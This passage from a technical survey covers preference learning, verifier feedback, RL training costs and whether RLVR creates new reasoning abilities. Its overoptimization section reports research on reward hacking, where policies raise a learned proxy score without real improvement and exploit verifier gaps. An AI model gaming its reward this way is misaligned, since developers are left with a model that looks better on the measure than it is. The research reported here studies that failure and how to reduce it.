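Under the Bradley-Terry model, a nearly even split of choices means that two responses are about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that it can also mean that people missed the difference. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing A are

aΔ + b

where Δ is the difference in quality that a person would see after careful thought, a is the attention paid to it, and b is a bias, such as a habit of choosing the first response.

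With no bias, a true difference of 2 and full attention (a = 1), 88% of people choose the better response. If attention falls to 0.1, only 55% do. A true difference of 0.2 with full attention also gives 55%, so an analyst can't tell from the choices alone whether most readers missed a serious error or noticed a trivial flaw. Each choice still has almost one bit of entropy, but very little of it concerns quality. With a true difference of 2, even an analyst who knew the attention level and the size of the difference would need at least 82 choices to identify the better response with at most a 5% chance of error when attention is 0.1, compared with at least two at full attention.

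Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, because the last difference is easy to see. The majority prefers the better option in every pair, yet a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons ranks B above A, because B's large win over C raises its score more than its narrow loss to A lowers it.

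Xing looked for inconsistencies that no single set of scores could reproduce in 15,001 votes comparing 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare anonymous responses. These inconsistencies made up 4.2% of the voting pattern, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). The effect is small, and inattention may not be the cause, since combining votes from different people on different prompts can produce the same pattern.

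An answer matcher's reliability doesn't depend on the length of the solution. It distinguishes x = 7 from x = 11 as reliably after ten pages of algebra as after two lines, although it doesn't check the algebra.

### Optimizing a learned score too far

A reward model imperfectly copies people's judgments, so a policy can score higher without improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on comparisons labeled by the gold model, then optimized the proxy scores with PPO or with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one.

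As optimization continued, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in the gold score was approximately

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2, or about 150 samples, and falls to zero at d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

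They suggest two main causes. Selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for responses that the proxy overrates by chance, so the real gain is smaller than it appears. The fall after the peak comes mostly from responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the policy may keep lengthening its answers after this stops helping. Using a larger proxy or training it on more comparisons reduced the damage. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy.

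In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K from the reference model, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Once K passes about log M, moving further from the reference model brings no more benefit and risks over-optimization. They tested how the gain depends on M using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

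The gain grows slowly with the number of comparisons, M. If it is proportional to √(log M), increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the gain by only 40%. Doubling the gain available from 600 comparisons would take 600⁴, or about 130 billion, comparisons. The exact curve is less certain, because log M without the square root fitted some of the results equally well. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy.

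The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that although DPO leaves out the reward model, its results still deteriorate as the policy moves further from the reference model, much as they do with methods that use a reward model.

An exact verifier removes the cause that Gao and colleagues studied, because it still accepts x = 11 and rejects x = 7 however far the policy moves. But real verifiers can have gaps that a policy learns to exploit, and even an accurate one measures only part of what a developer wants. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) found that when they trained on GSM8K with a verifier, the average score across their benchmarks usually fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. Adding a reward model's score to the verifier's reward didn't fix this. It gave worse GSM8K results than the verifier alone and made the average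 score more erratic.

### Pairs labeled by a verifier

A program can build the preference pairs for DPO without human judgments. It samples several attempts at a problem, checks them, and pairs every attempt that passes with every attempt that fails. If two of eight attempts pass, this gives 12 pairs. If all eight pass or all eight fail, it gives none, so DPO, like GRPO, can't learn from those attempts.

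Qi and colleagues built pairs this way for their logic puzzles, in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. They trained Gemma 3 4B on puzzles with two or three characters and tested it on puzzles with two to eight. One round of DPO raised its accuracy from 31.0% to 46.6%, about 6 points higher than one round of training on its own verdicts. On puzzles with six to eight characters, accuracy rose from 10.3% to 21.4%. A second round on puzzles with four or five characters raised overall accuracy to 53.3%, while training on all these sizes together reached 48.8%.

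A fixed set of pairs goes out of date as the model changes. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) tests how much this matters by comparing several training methods on the same mathematics problems. Offline DPO generates all its responses before training, online DPO generates new ones throughout, and semi-online DPO generates them with a model that is updated only every few steps. The online and semi-online versions beat offline DPO by a wide margin, and online DPO finished slightly ahead of GRPO. Tasks without a verifier showed the same pattern. Fresh responses therefore mattered much more than whether the update used pairs or group averages. With online DPO, however, the model's responses to the mathematics problems became very short unless the reference model was also updated.

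### The three training stages of Tülu 3

A program can count the words in an explanation but can't check whether it suits a beginner. Kim and colleagues list customer service, education and safety-critical decisions among the areas where a reliable verifier is difficult or impossible to build. Developers who want a general assistant therefore often combine preferences with verifiers, as Lambert and colleagues did for Tülu 3.

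The 8-billion-parameter model went through supervised fine-tuning on about 939,000 prompts, then DPO on about 271,000 preference pairs, and finally RLVR on the roughly 30,000 prompts described earlier. GPT-4o supplied the preferences by rating four responses to each prompt from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average rating became the chosen one, and a random lower-rated response became the rejected one.

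| Test (8-billion-parameter model) | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.2% | 84.3% | 87.6% |
| MATH | 31.5% | 42.0% | 43.7% |
| IFEval (following stated requirements) | 72.8% | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (wins in comparisons judged by a model) | 12.4% | 33.5% | 34.5% |
| Safety, average of six tests | 93.1% | 87.2% | 85.5% |

On AlpacaEval 2, which covers the general quality of responses, almost all the improvement came from training on preferences. Most of the improvement in mathematics did too, but DPO came first, when there was more room to improve, and used about nine times as many examples, so this doesn't show that preferences work better than a verifier for mathematics. In the 405-billion-parameter version, the MATH score fell from 63.4% to 59.9% during DPO, then rose to 67.3% during RLVR.

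The preference stage also gave RLVR a better starting point. In earlier experiments on GSM8K, RLVR reached the same training reward from the SFT model as from the DPO model, but the policy moved further from its starting point when it began from the SFT model. Starting from the stronger DPO model also usually led to better test scores. The safety score fell during both DPO and RLVR. The RLVR verifiers checked only answers and stated constraints, so they did not reward safety.

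Developers can also use both signals in a single stage, as DeepSeek did at the end of R1's training. *G3PO* (2026), which combines verifiers and preferences in one algorithm, notes that GRPO can give different combinations of rewards the same advantage, so the policy can't learn to tell them apart. GDPO, a variant of GRPO, normalizes each reward separately to preserve the distinction.

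## What each kind of supervision costs

A developer who trains a model on worked solutions, step labels or preferences pays mostly for data. A developer who uses a verifier pays for problems and a way to check solutions, and then for the compute to generate new rollouts at every training step.

The computing figures below come from published runs. The figures for human work are estimates that assume a wage of $25 an hour.

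### The price of one example

To build PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 human step labels on 101,599 solutions. They kept about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions after discarding those used for quality control and those on tasks that labelers couldn't finish. At an assumed 20 seconds per label and $25 an hour, the labeling would have taken about 6,000 hours and cost $150,000, or $2 for each solution kept. The total could be as low as $45,000 (10 seconds at $15 an hour) or as high as $900,000 (a minute at $50 an hour).

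Before the main phase, each labeler had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. Choosing convincing wrong solutions to label reduced the cost. In a smaller experiment, each label chosen this way was worth about 2.6 randomly chosen ones. Lightman and colleagues point out that when no program can check the final answer, a person needs about as much time to judge a whole solution as to find its first mistake. Step labels are therefore expensive mainly compared with an automatic check.

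Models can supply preferences and worked solutions much more cheaply than people. To train a reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair of responses four times, and kept 66,000 pairs. If each judgment used 3,000 tokens at $1 per million, a pair cost 1.2 cents. A person paid $25 an hour who spent two minutes on it would cost 83 cents. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that creating R1's fine-tuning data took 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000, which is about 1.2 cents for each of the roughly 800,000 samples. That excludes the cost of paying people to check and rewrite some of the samples, and of building the model that wrote them.

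| Supervision | Paid once | Paid per example | Paid at each training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions from people | Problems, instructions | $4 for ten minutes' work (estimate) | Training on fixed text |
| Worked solutions from a model | A teacher model | 1.2 cents of computing (R1's data) | Training on fixed text |
| Step labels from people | Screening labelers, training a PRM | $2 per solution (estimate) | Rollouts, PRM scores, updates |
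| Preferences from people | Instructions, usually a reward model | 83 cents per pair (estimate) | Rollouts, reward-model scores, updates (offline DPO needs only updates) |
| Preferences from a model | A judge, usually a reward model | 1.2 cents per pair (estimate) | The same as for human preferences |
| Verifier feedback | Problems, reference answers or tests, a verifier | Nothing for labels | Rollouts, checks, updates: 0.007 to 3.8 cents per rollout in the two runs below |

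### Where the bill for verifier feedback arises

Each step of R1-Zero's training used 512 rollouts, 16 for each of 32 problems. At the original limit of 32,768 tokens per rollout, a step could produce at most 16.8 million tokens. The later limit doubled that maximum. Actual rollouts were shorter. If they averaged 6,000 tokens, about the length of a mathematics sample in R1's fine-tuning data, each step produced 3.1 million tokens and all 10,400 steps together produced about 32 billion.

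The run used 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, it cost $202,000, or $19 per step and 3.8 cents per rollout. R1's later training cost another $82,000, and the fine-tuning data brought the total to $294,000. That total excludes pre-training and the earlier experiments on a smaller model.

Generation is slow because each token depends on the ones before it. A GPU can process all the tokens in a finished rollout together during training, but to generate a rollout it has to fetch the model's weights from memory for every new token, and it does very little arithmetic with each weight. Rollouts generated side by side can share each fetch, but the GPU still does less arithmetic per hour than in pre-training. GRPO increases the amount of generation by requiring several rollouts per problem, which is why the research firm SemiAnalysis calls this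 kind of training inference-heavy.

Waiting for the slowest rollout also adds to the cost, because GPUs sit idle. If the average rollout has 6,000 tokens and one runs to 32,768, that one takes more than five times as long. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared generating a large batch and then making several updates from it with PipelineRL, which generates continuously and gives the generators new weights as soon as the trainer finishes an update. Both reached similar final accuracy, but PipelineRL used less compute because it left fewer GPUs idle. They also cut off very long reasoning by inserting a sentence telling the model that its time was up.

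Checking a numerical answer costs almost nothing, but running software tests can be expensive if the GPUs have to wait. Suppose each training step produces 512 rollouts, and each rollout needs 30 seconds of testing on an ordinary processor that costs 5 cents an hour. Over 10,400 steps, the tests cost about $2,200. If 512 GPUs sat idle during those 30 seconds at every step, the lost GPU time would cost about $89,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

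### Building problems and environments

R1-Zero's training went through its problem set 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 problems. At $1 each, the problems would have cost as much as the GPU time, and at $10 each, ten times as much. Developers avoid most of this expense when they can reuse exam questions that already have reference answers.

Training a model to act as an agent, for example to repair software, also requires environments, each containing a task, the files and tools the model can use, and a check on the result. Lambert estimates that current large-scale training uses about 1 million environments. They would cost $10 million in total at $10 each, or $1 billion at $1,000 each. These prices are illustrative, but they show why developers have a strong reason to generate environments automatically.

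Developers can reuse an environment for several generations of models, so its cost per rollout falls with use. It stops being useful for training once a model passes its tasks every time.

### Growth relative to pre-training

Lambert compares the GPU-hours that developers spent on reinforcement learning and on pre-training for the same model:

| Model | Pre-training | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
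|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 5% |
| Beam (October 2026) | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | Over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | About 0.11 million (estimate) | About 0.44 million | About 4 times (estimate) |

Beam is a 501-billion-parameter model from the American company Reflection AI (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). Thinking Machines, which developed Inkling 2 Small, disclosed how long pre-training took but not how many GPUs it used, so Lambert estimated that number. Khatri and colleagues give a lower ratio for DeepSeek, 3.75%, because they count only R1-Zero, while Lambert includes the later work on R1.

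These ratios overstate reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic because GPUs do fewer operations per hour while generating rollouts. If GPUs did a third as much arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning as in pre-training, Beam's ratio would fall from 1.7 to about 0.6 and Inkling's from 4 to about 1.3.

A high ratio can also mean that pre-training used little compute. Inkling's reinforcement learning took only about three times as many GPU-hours as R1's, while Beam's took about 50 times as many as R1's. Beam's run produced more than 100 million rollouts, which took at most about four GPU-minutes each on average. At an illustrative $4 per GPU-hour, the run would have cost $28 million.

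The largest laboratories are making the same shift. Lambert cites SemiAnalysis figures for the combined compute of Anthropic and OpenAI. Pre-training's share falls from 67% at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while the share for post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for later quarters are estimates, and post-training includes more than RLVR.

### A 7-billion-parameter model for $4.71

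At the low end of the cost scale, *PocketRL* (Chung and Du, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in 7.3 hours on a single RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. The run cost $4.71 at an average rental price of 64.5 cents an hour. It made 500 updates, each using eight rollouts for each of 16 problems, so the 64,000 rollouts cost about 0.007 cents each. Answers were limited to 3,000 tokens. The average answer on test problems shrank from about 1,100 tokens to about 600, so the run probably generated between 38 and 70 million tokens.

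The main obstacle was memory. Standard training of this model needs 113 GiB for several copies of the weights and for the optimizer's running averages of the gradient. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB. PocketRL needs 18 GiB because of two changes:

- It stores each layer's gradient along only 128 directions, chosen to match the directions in which the layer's inputs vary most. In tests on a smaller model, this kept 45% of the gradient's squared size, compared with 7% for random directions.
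- It uses the same 16-bit weights for training and generation. Four extra bits per weight carry the rounding error forward, so that many small updates can add up instead of disappearing.

An autonomous AI research agent found both techniques, and Chung and Du then reproduced and extended its experiments.

The model trained with PocketRL averaged 43.0% across six mathematics tests. Training with uncompressed gradients needed two H100 GPUs, cost $46.42 and reached 40.1%. Six models that other groups trained from the same base model cost an estimated $54 to $1,077 each and averaged 42.1%. Two of those six scored higher than PocketRL's model, with 45.0% for $112 and 45.2% for $944. Much of the saving comes from fitting the run onto a cheaper GPU. In one comparison, running PocketRL on an RTX 5090 took 44% longer than on an H100 but cost 72% less.

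The $4.71 covers one successful run but not pre-training, writing the 8,552 MATH problems, evaluation or the experiments that led to the method. The gain depends on how the base model chooses tokens. On 500 MATH problems, the base model scores 30.2% with random sampling and 50.0% when it always picks the most likely token. The trained model scored 79.9% with sampling.

### Returns to more compute

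Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how accuracy grows with reinforcement learning compute. They fit an S-shaped curve to the pass rate on held-out problems from the training set:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is compute, R₀ the starting pass rate and A the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, close to a measured value, the model has made 80% of its possible gain at twice C_mid, 94% at four times and 98% at eight times.

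The ScaleRL recipe combines existing techniques, including CISPO, PipelineRL and the removal of problems the model already solves at least 90% of the time. Researchers used it to train an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half.

Training recipes differed in their accuracy ceilings as well as their speed. Using 32-bit precision in the output layer raised the ceiling of an early version from 52% to 61%. Longer rollouts and larger batches slowed progress at first but led to higher final accuracy, so a short experiment can favor the wrong recipe. But undoing any single choice in the complete recipe mostly made training less efficient and barely changed the ceiling. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, though a larger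 model also takes more compute to pre-train.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that most runs end long before the plateau, and that a simpler formula works just as well for them. In this formula, accuracy rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles. SemiAnalysis reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the same pattern. Both formulas fitted the measured results almost perfectly. Forecasts for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable. So neither study shows that a small run can predict the result of one a hundred times larger.

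### Training more or reasoning for longer

A developer can also improve results by letting a trained model reason for longer, which uses more inference compute. Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute.

Ord estimated this from two OpenAI charts of o1's accuracy on AIME. Both plot compute on a logarithmic axis without numbers, and each covers about a hundredfold increase. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute and from about 33% to 66% with more training compute. Ord treats the training slope as half the inference slope, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in training compute as in inference compute. A chart for o3 supports a similar estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training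 compute. The exact factor is uncertain. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, a 60-point gain would take about 4,300 times as much training compute, rather than the 10,000 times that Ord's halved slope implies.

Early increases in reinforcement learning compute were still worthwhile because it was such a small part of the total. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to total training compute. Once it uses as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded in October 2025 that reinforcement learning would soon become too expensive to scale much further.

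Training is a one-time cost, while longer reasoning costs more every time someone uses the model. Ord estimates that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as tripling inference. Tripling inference adds twice the original running cost, so the extra training is cheaper if it costs less than that added amount over the model's lifetime. Training can also raise the running cost by making answers longer. Ord attributes most of the improvement in the first reasoning models to their ability to use much longer chains of thought, about 30 times longer in one example. But PocketRL's answers became shorter, and Reflection trained Beam to finish tasks in fewer tokens.

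In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI accepts that longer reasoning is often cheaper for tasks a model can already solve. It doubts Ord's 10,000-fold figure because he had few data points and because better algorithms can make the training curve steeper. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's, though at much lower compute than o1 or o3 used.

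Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. Because GPT-5.2 had a higher price per token, the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months.

Beam and Inkling show that some developers have since used more GPU-hours for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. Those developers evidently considered the gains worth the compute, but the totals don't show how much each additional GPU-hour improved the models.

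### When each kind of supervision is cheapest

Verifier feedback is cheapest when problems and reference answers already exist, rollouts are short, checks are quick and the model succeeds reasonably often. If a rollout costs c and passes with probability p, each success costs c/p on average:

| Pass rate | At R1-Zero's price per rollout | At PocketRL's price per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15 cents | 0.03 cents |
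| 1% | $3.80 | 0.7 cents |
| 0.1% | $38 | 7 cents |

At R1-Zero's price, a $4 human solution costs about as much as one correct solution from a model with a 1% pass rate, and is cheaper at lower pass rates. For a small model with short rollouts, human solutions are usually more expensive unless the model almost never succeeds. The comparison is rough because the model also learns from failed rollouts, and a worked solution gives feedback on every token.

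Human step labels make more sense when attempts are long, successes are rare and one PRM can serve many training runs. Otherwise, a program can estimate step values from continuations. In the earlier example, scoring a ten-step solution this way required generating as much text as 36 full solutions. That would cost at most 0.3 cents at PocketRL's price per rollout, but up to $1.40 at R1-Zero's, which is not far below the estimated $2 for human labels. Preferences are worth paying for when a verifier can't check the quality that matters.

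When a stronger model already exists, training on its outputs is usually the cheapest kind of supervision. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's 800,000 samples would cost roughly $3,000, assuming 2.5 passes through the data, 400 trillion operations per second per GPU and $2 per GPU-hour. Creating R1 first would add $294,000 plus the cost of pre-training. Divided among the six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, the $294,000 comes to $49,000 each.

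A general-purpose teacher can be poor value on a specialized task with a reward that is inexpensive to compute. In *Rec-R1* (2025), supervised fine-tuning for a recommendation task on data generated by GPT-4o cost about $15.60. Reinforcement learning matched the result after 210 seconds on two A100 GPUs, at a cost of 48 cents, and the model kept improving with further training.

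## Whether training adds new abilities or makes old ones more reliable

Part of PocketRL's gain came from an ability the base model already had but used unreliably when sampling answers. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR's gains generally come from such existing abilities. If they do, RLVR can't take a model beyond what it learned in pre-training, however much compute a developer uses for rollouts.

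### Where base models overtake trained ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions by giving both many attempts at each problem. They treated pass@1 as a measure of reliability and pass@k at a large k as a measure of how many problems a model can solve at all. Their mathematics tests covered Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on six benchmarks.

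The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The same pattern held for programming tasks and problems with images.

The curves can cross because pass@1 is the average pass rate, while pass@k at a large k is roughly the share of problems whose pass rate isn't close to zero. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises one pass rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

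Lucky guesses could also explain a base model's success over many attempts. A program that picked at random from the 1,000 possible AIME answers would solve 23% of the problems within 256 attempts and 64% within 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the problems each model rarely solved. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model produced at least one sound chain of thought for five of the six problems they could judge. Lucky guesses are less of a concern in programming tasks, because a guess is very unlikely to pass every unit test.

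Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. Under the base model, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the base model's own most typical solutions. They conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than its base model at every k they tested, so they credit distillation with adding new reasoning patterns.

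The perplexity test is the weaker part of the argument. It used only two AIME problems, and perplexity averages over all the tokens in a response. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, one decisive token with a probability of one in a million would raise perplexity by only about 1.4%. The test would therefore miss it if training had taught the model one crucial step that the base model almost never takes.

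### What a limited number of attempts can show

A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts any base model would eventually write any solution. Yue and colleagues accept this and limit their claim to practical numbers of attempts. "Beyond the base model" then means beyond what the base model can do within a chosen number of attempts.

If a model fails a problem 256 times in a row, its pass rate is probably below about 1.2%, but it may not be zero. Suppose training raises a pass rate from 0.1% to 1%. The base model has a 23% chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts, and the trained model has a 92% chance. If a test records only "solved" or "unsolved", this improvement will usually look like a new ability, although training has only made a rare success ten times as common.

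Whether such a change counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition of "new." At R1-Zero's 3.8 cents per rollout, finding a solution that appears once in a million attempts would cost $38,000. If training made the model produce that solution reliably, someone who needs it would benefit as much as if the model had learned it from scratch.

The sampling settings also affect the result. Yue and colleagues used a common setting that discards the least likely tokens at each step, up to about 5% of the total probability. A solution that needs a discarded token can't appear at that setting, no matter how many attempts the model makes, even though the model assigns that solution some probability.

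### Updates that can't raise pass@256

During training, pass@1 can rise while pass@k at a large k falls, a pattern researchers call diversity collapse. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that this fall is poor evidence about whether a model has learned anything new, because most RLVR updates can't raise pass@256.

If one of eight rollouts passes, the natural estimate of the pass rate p is 1/8. The probability of failing 256 times in a row is then (7/8)^256, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, so pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can make success more reliable, but it can barely raise pass@256. It can also concentrate the model's probability on a few favored solutions, which may make rare solutions to other problems less likely.

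One success in eight rollouts doesn't prove that the pass rate p is 1/8. Chen and colleagues account for this by treating all pass rates as equally likely before the rollouts. On that assumption, a small increase in p raises pass@256 about 32 times as much when none of the eight rollouts passed as when one did. GRPO makes no update from a group with no passes, so it doesn't train on the problems with the most room to improve.

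Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. These are its average scores on Minerva and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems:

| Stage | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| Epoch 5 | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| Epoch 20 | 37.7% | 70.6% |

Over the last 15 epochs, pass@1 barely rose and pass@256 fell by 4.6 points. By the end, the model solved 64% of the training problems in at least seven of eight rollouts, up from 16%. Stopping at epoch 5 would have avoided only about half of the drop in pass@256, which had already fallen by 4.5 points.

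The averages obscure both gains and losses. On three benchmarks not used in training, the base model failed all 256 attempts on 265 problems and solved 711 at least once. After 20 epochs, the trained model solved 38 of the 265 but no longer solved 152 of the 711.

Some of these changes are due to chance, since a problem that goes from no successes to one may have the same pass rate as before. If a problem's pass rate had not changed, five successes would all fall in the second set of 256 attempts about 3% of the time. Only 3 of the 38 gains involved at least five successes, compared with 32 of the 152 losses. An unchanged model would show about as many large gains as large losses, so the losses are clearly real. Three large gains among 265 problems are weak evidence that training created new abilities.

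An intervention gives better evidence for the overtraining account. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Updating only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256. Training on the all-fail problems improved the model only by making wrong attempts less likely, as in the experiments by Zhu, Xia and colleagues described earlier.

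The full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, gives the most weight to problems with few or no successes and skips those the model solves at least half the time. Its pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's on three benchmarks and 10 points (three problems) higher on AIME 2025. On OlympiadBench, its pass@1 was 2.5 points below GRPO's. The method is therefore better at preserving what the base model could do than at extending it. Each result comes from a single training run.

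### Solutions the model no longer starts

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the losses to problems that the base model solves about 0.2% to 10% of the time. Groups of eight rollouts on these problems often contain no success, so training does little to reinforce the rare correct solution. Updates from easier problems keep changing the same parameters, and the model can lose the solution before training ever samples it.

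Zhou samples the base model eight times on each problem. If every attempt fails, Zhou replaces the usual update on that problem with a penalty for moving away from the base model. In three training runs, this improved both pass@1 and pass@256 compared with GRPO. Chen and colleagues propose nearly the opposite, concentrating updates on the problems where Zhou discourages change. Both approaches help, which suggests that researchers have not yet identified the cause of diversity collapse.

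A model can also stop producing a solution that it is still able to complete. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, tested this with Countdown puzzles, in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. A program can list every valid solution, so they could measure the share the model found. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, pass@1 rose from 5.1% at step 50 to 28.5% at step 275, while the share of valid solutions found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%.

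Zhou and Li then gave the model the opening of a solution it rarely chose, such as the first number and operation. The late model completed a valid solution of that kind 21.2% of the time with the opening and 1.8% without it. The step-50 model succeeded only 11.3% of the time with the same kind of opening. Training had made the model better at finishing these solutions but less likely to start them. A fall in pass@k therefore doesn't prove that a model has lost the underlying skill.

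### Longer training and curricula

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result. *ProRL* (2025), a study of prolonged reinforcement learning, concludes that it can. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) summarize that study in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* as finding that longer, carefully controlled training can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

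Training length alone can't be the reason, because pass@256 fell as training continued in both Yue's and Chen's experiments. But longer training can bring improvements that a short run misses. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 2,000 steps after it seemed to have stopped improving. The share of correct final answers, ignoring their format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

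Cai and colleagues change which problems the model trains on and give it worked solutions to some of them. They sample up to 256 answers to each training problem, then select ten problems that the model rarely solves and ten that it doesn't solve at all. A stronger model writes solutions to these 20 problems. They fine-tune the original model on those solutions, then train it with GRPO on a wider set of problems chosen to suit its current ability. They run the whole process three times.

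Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The base models had left 538 test problems unsolved in total. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that they had solved before.

These results show that reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow a model's range, but they aren't a test of verifier feedback alone. Cai and colleagues compare the curriculum with the base model and ordinary RLVR. Neither baseline uses the teacher's solutions, so the comparisons can't separate the effect of the solutions from that of the curriculum.

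Some of the starting scores are also surprisingly low. One of the five models, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a version of R1, scored 15.2% on MATH with a single attempt. DeepSeek's own distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 94.3% on the same benchmark. A gap this large suggests that many answers were unfinished or in the wrong format. If so, part of the gain may have come from fixing those problems.

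The star-graph experiment by Prakash and Buvanesh is a clearer example of a new ability. Once the training set included suitable easier puzzles, their model learned from verifier feedback alone to solve large puzzles that it had never solved in ordinary training.

### Improvement from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that a model can improve when its rewards have nothing to do with correctness, in which case it can't have learned from those rewards which answers are right. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised the MATH score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

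In theory, random rewards have no systematic effect. When the reward is independent of the response, the average policy gradient is the average reward times the average of ∇log π, and the latter is zero. Any consistent improvement must therefore come from another part of the training procedure or from how the model responds to random changes.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping. Clipping restrains unlikely tokens more than likely ones, so even random rewards can push a model towards what it already tends to write. For Qwen2.5-Math, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which often leads to right answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that this effect is too small to explain the gains, and that under random rewards clipping mainly changes how varied the output is. On its account, stronger models benefit more because they produce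 fewer wrong answers for the random rewards to reinforce.

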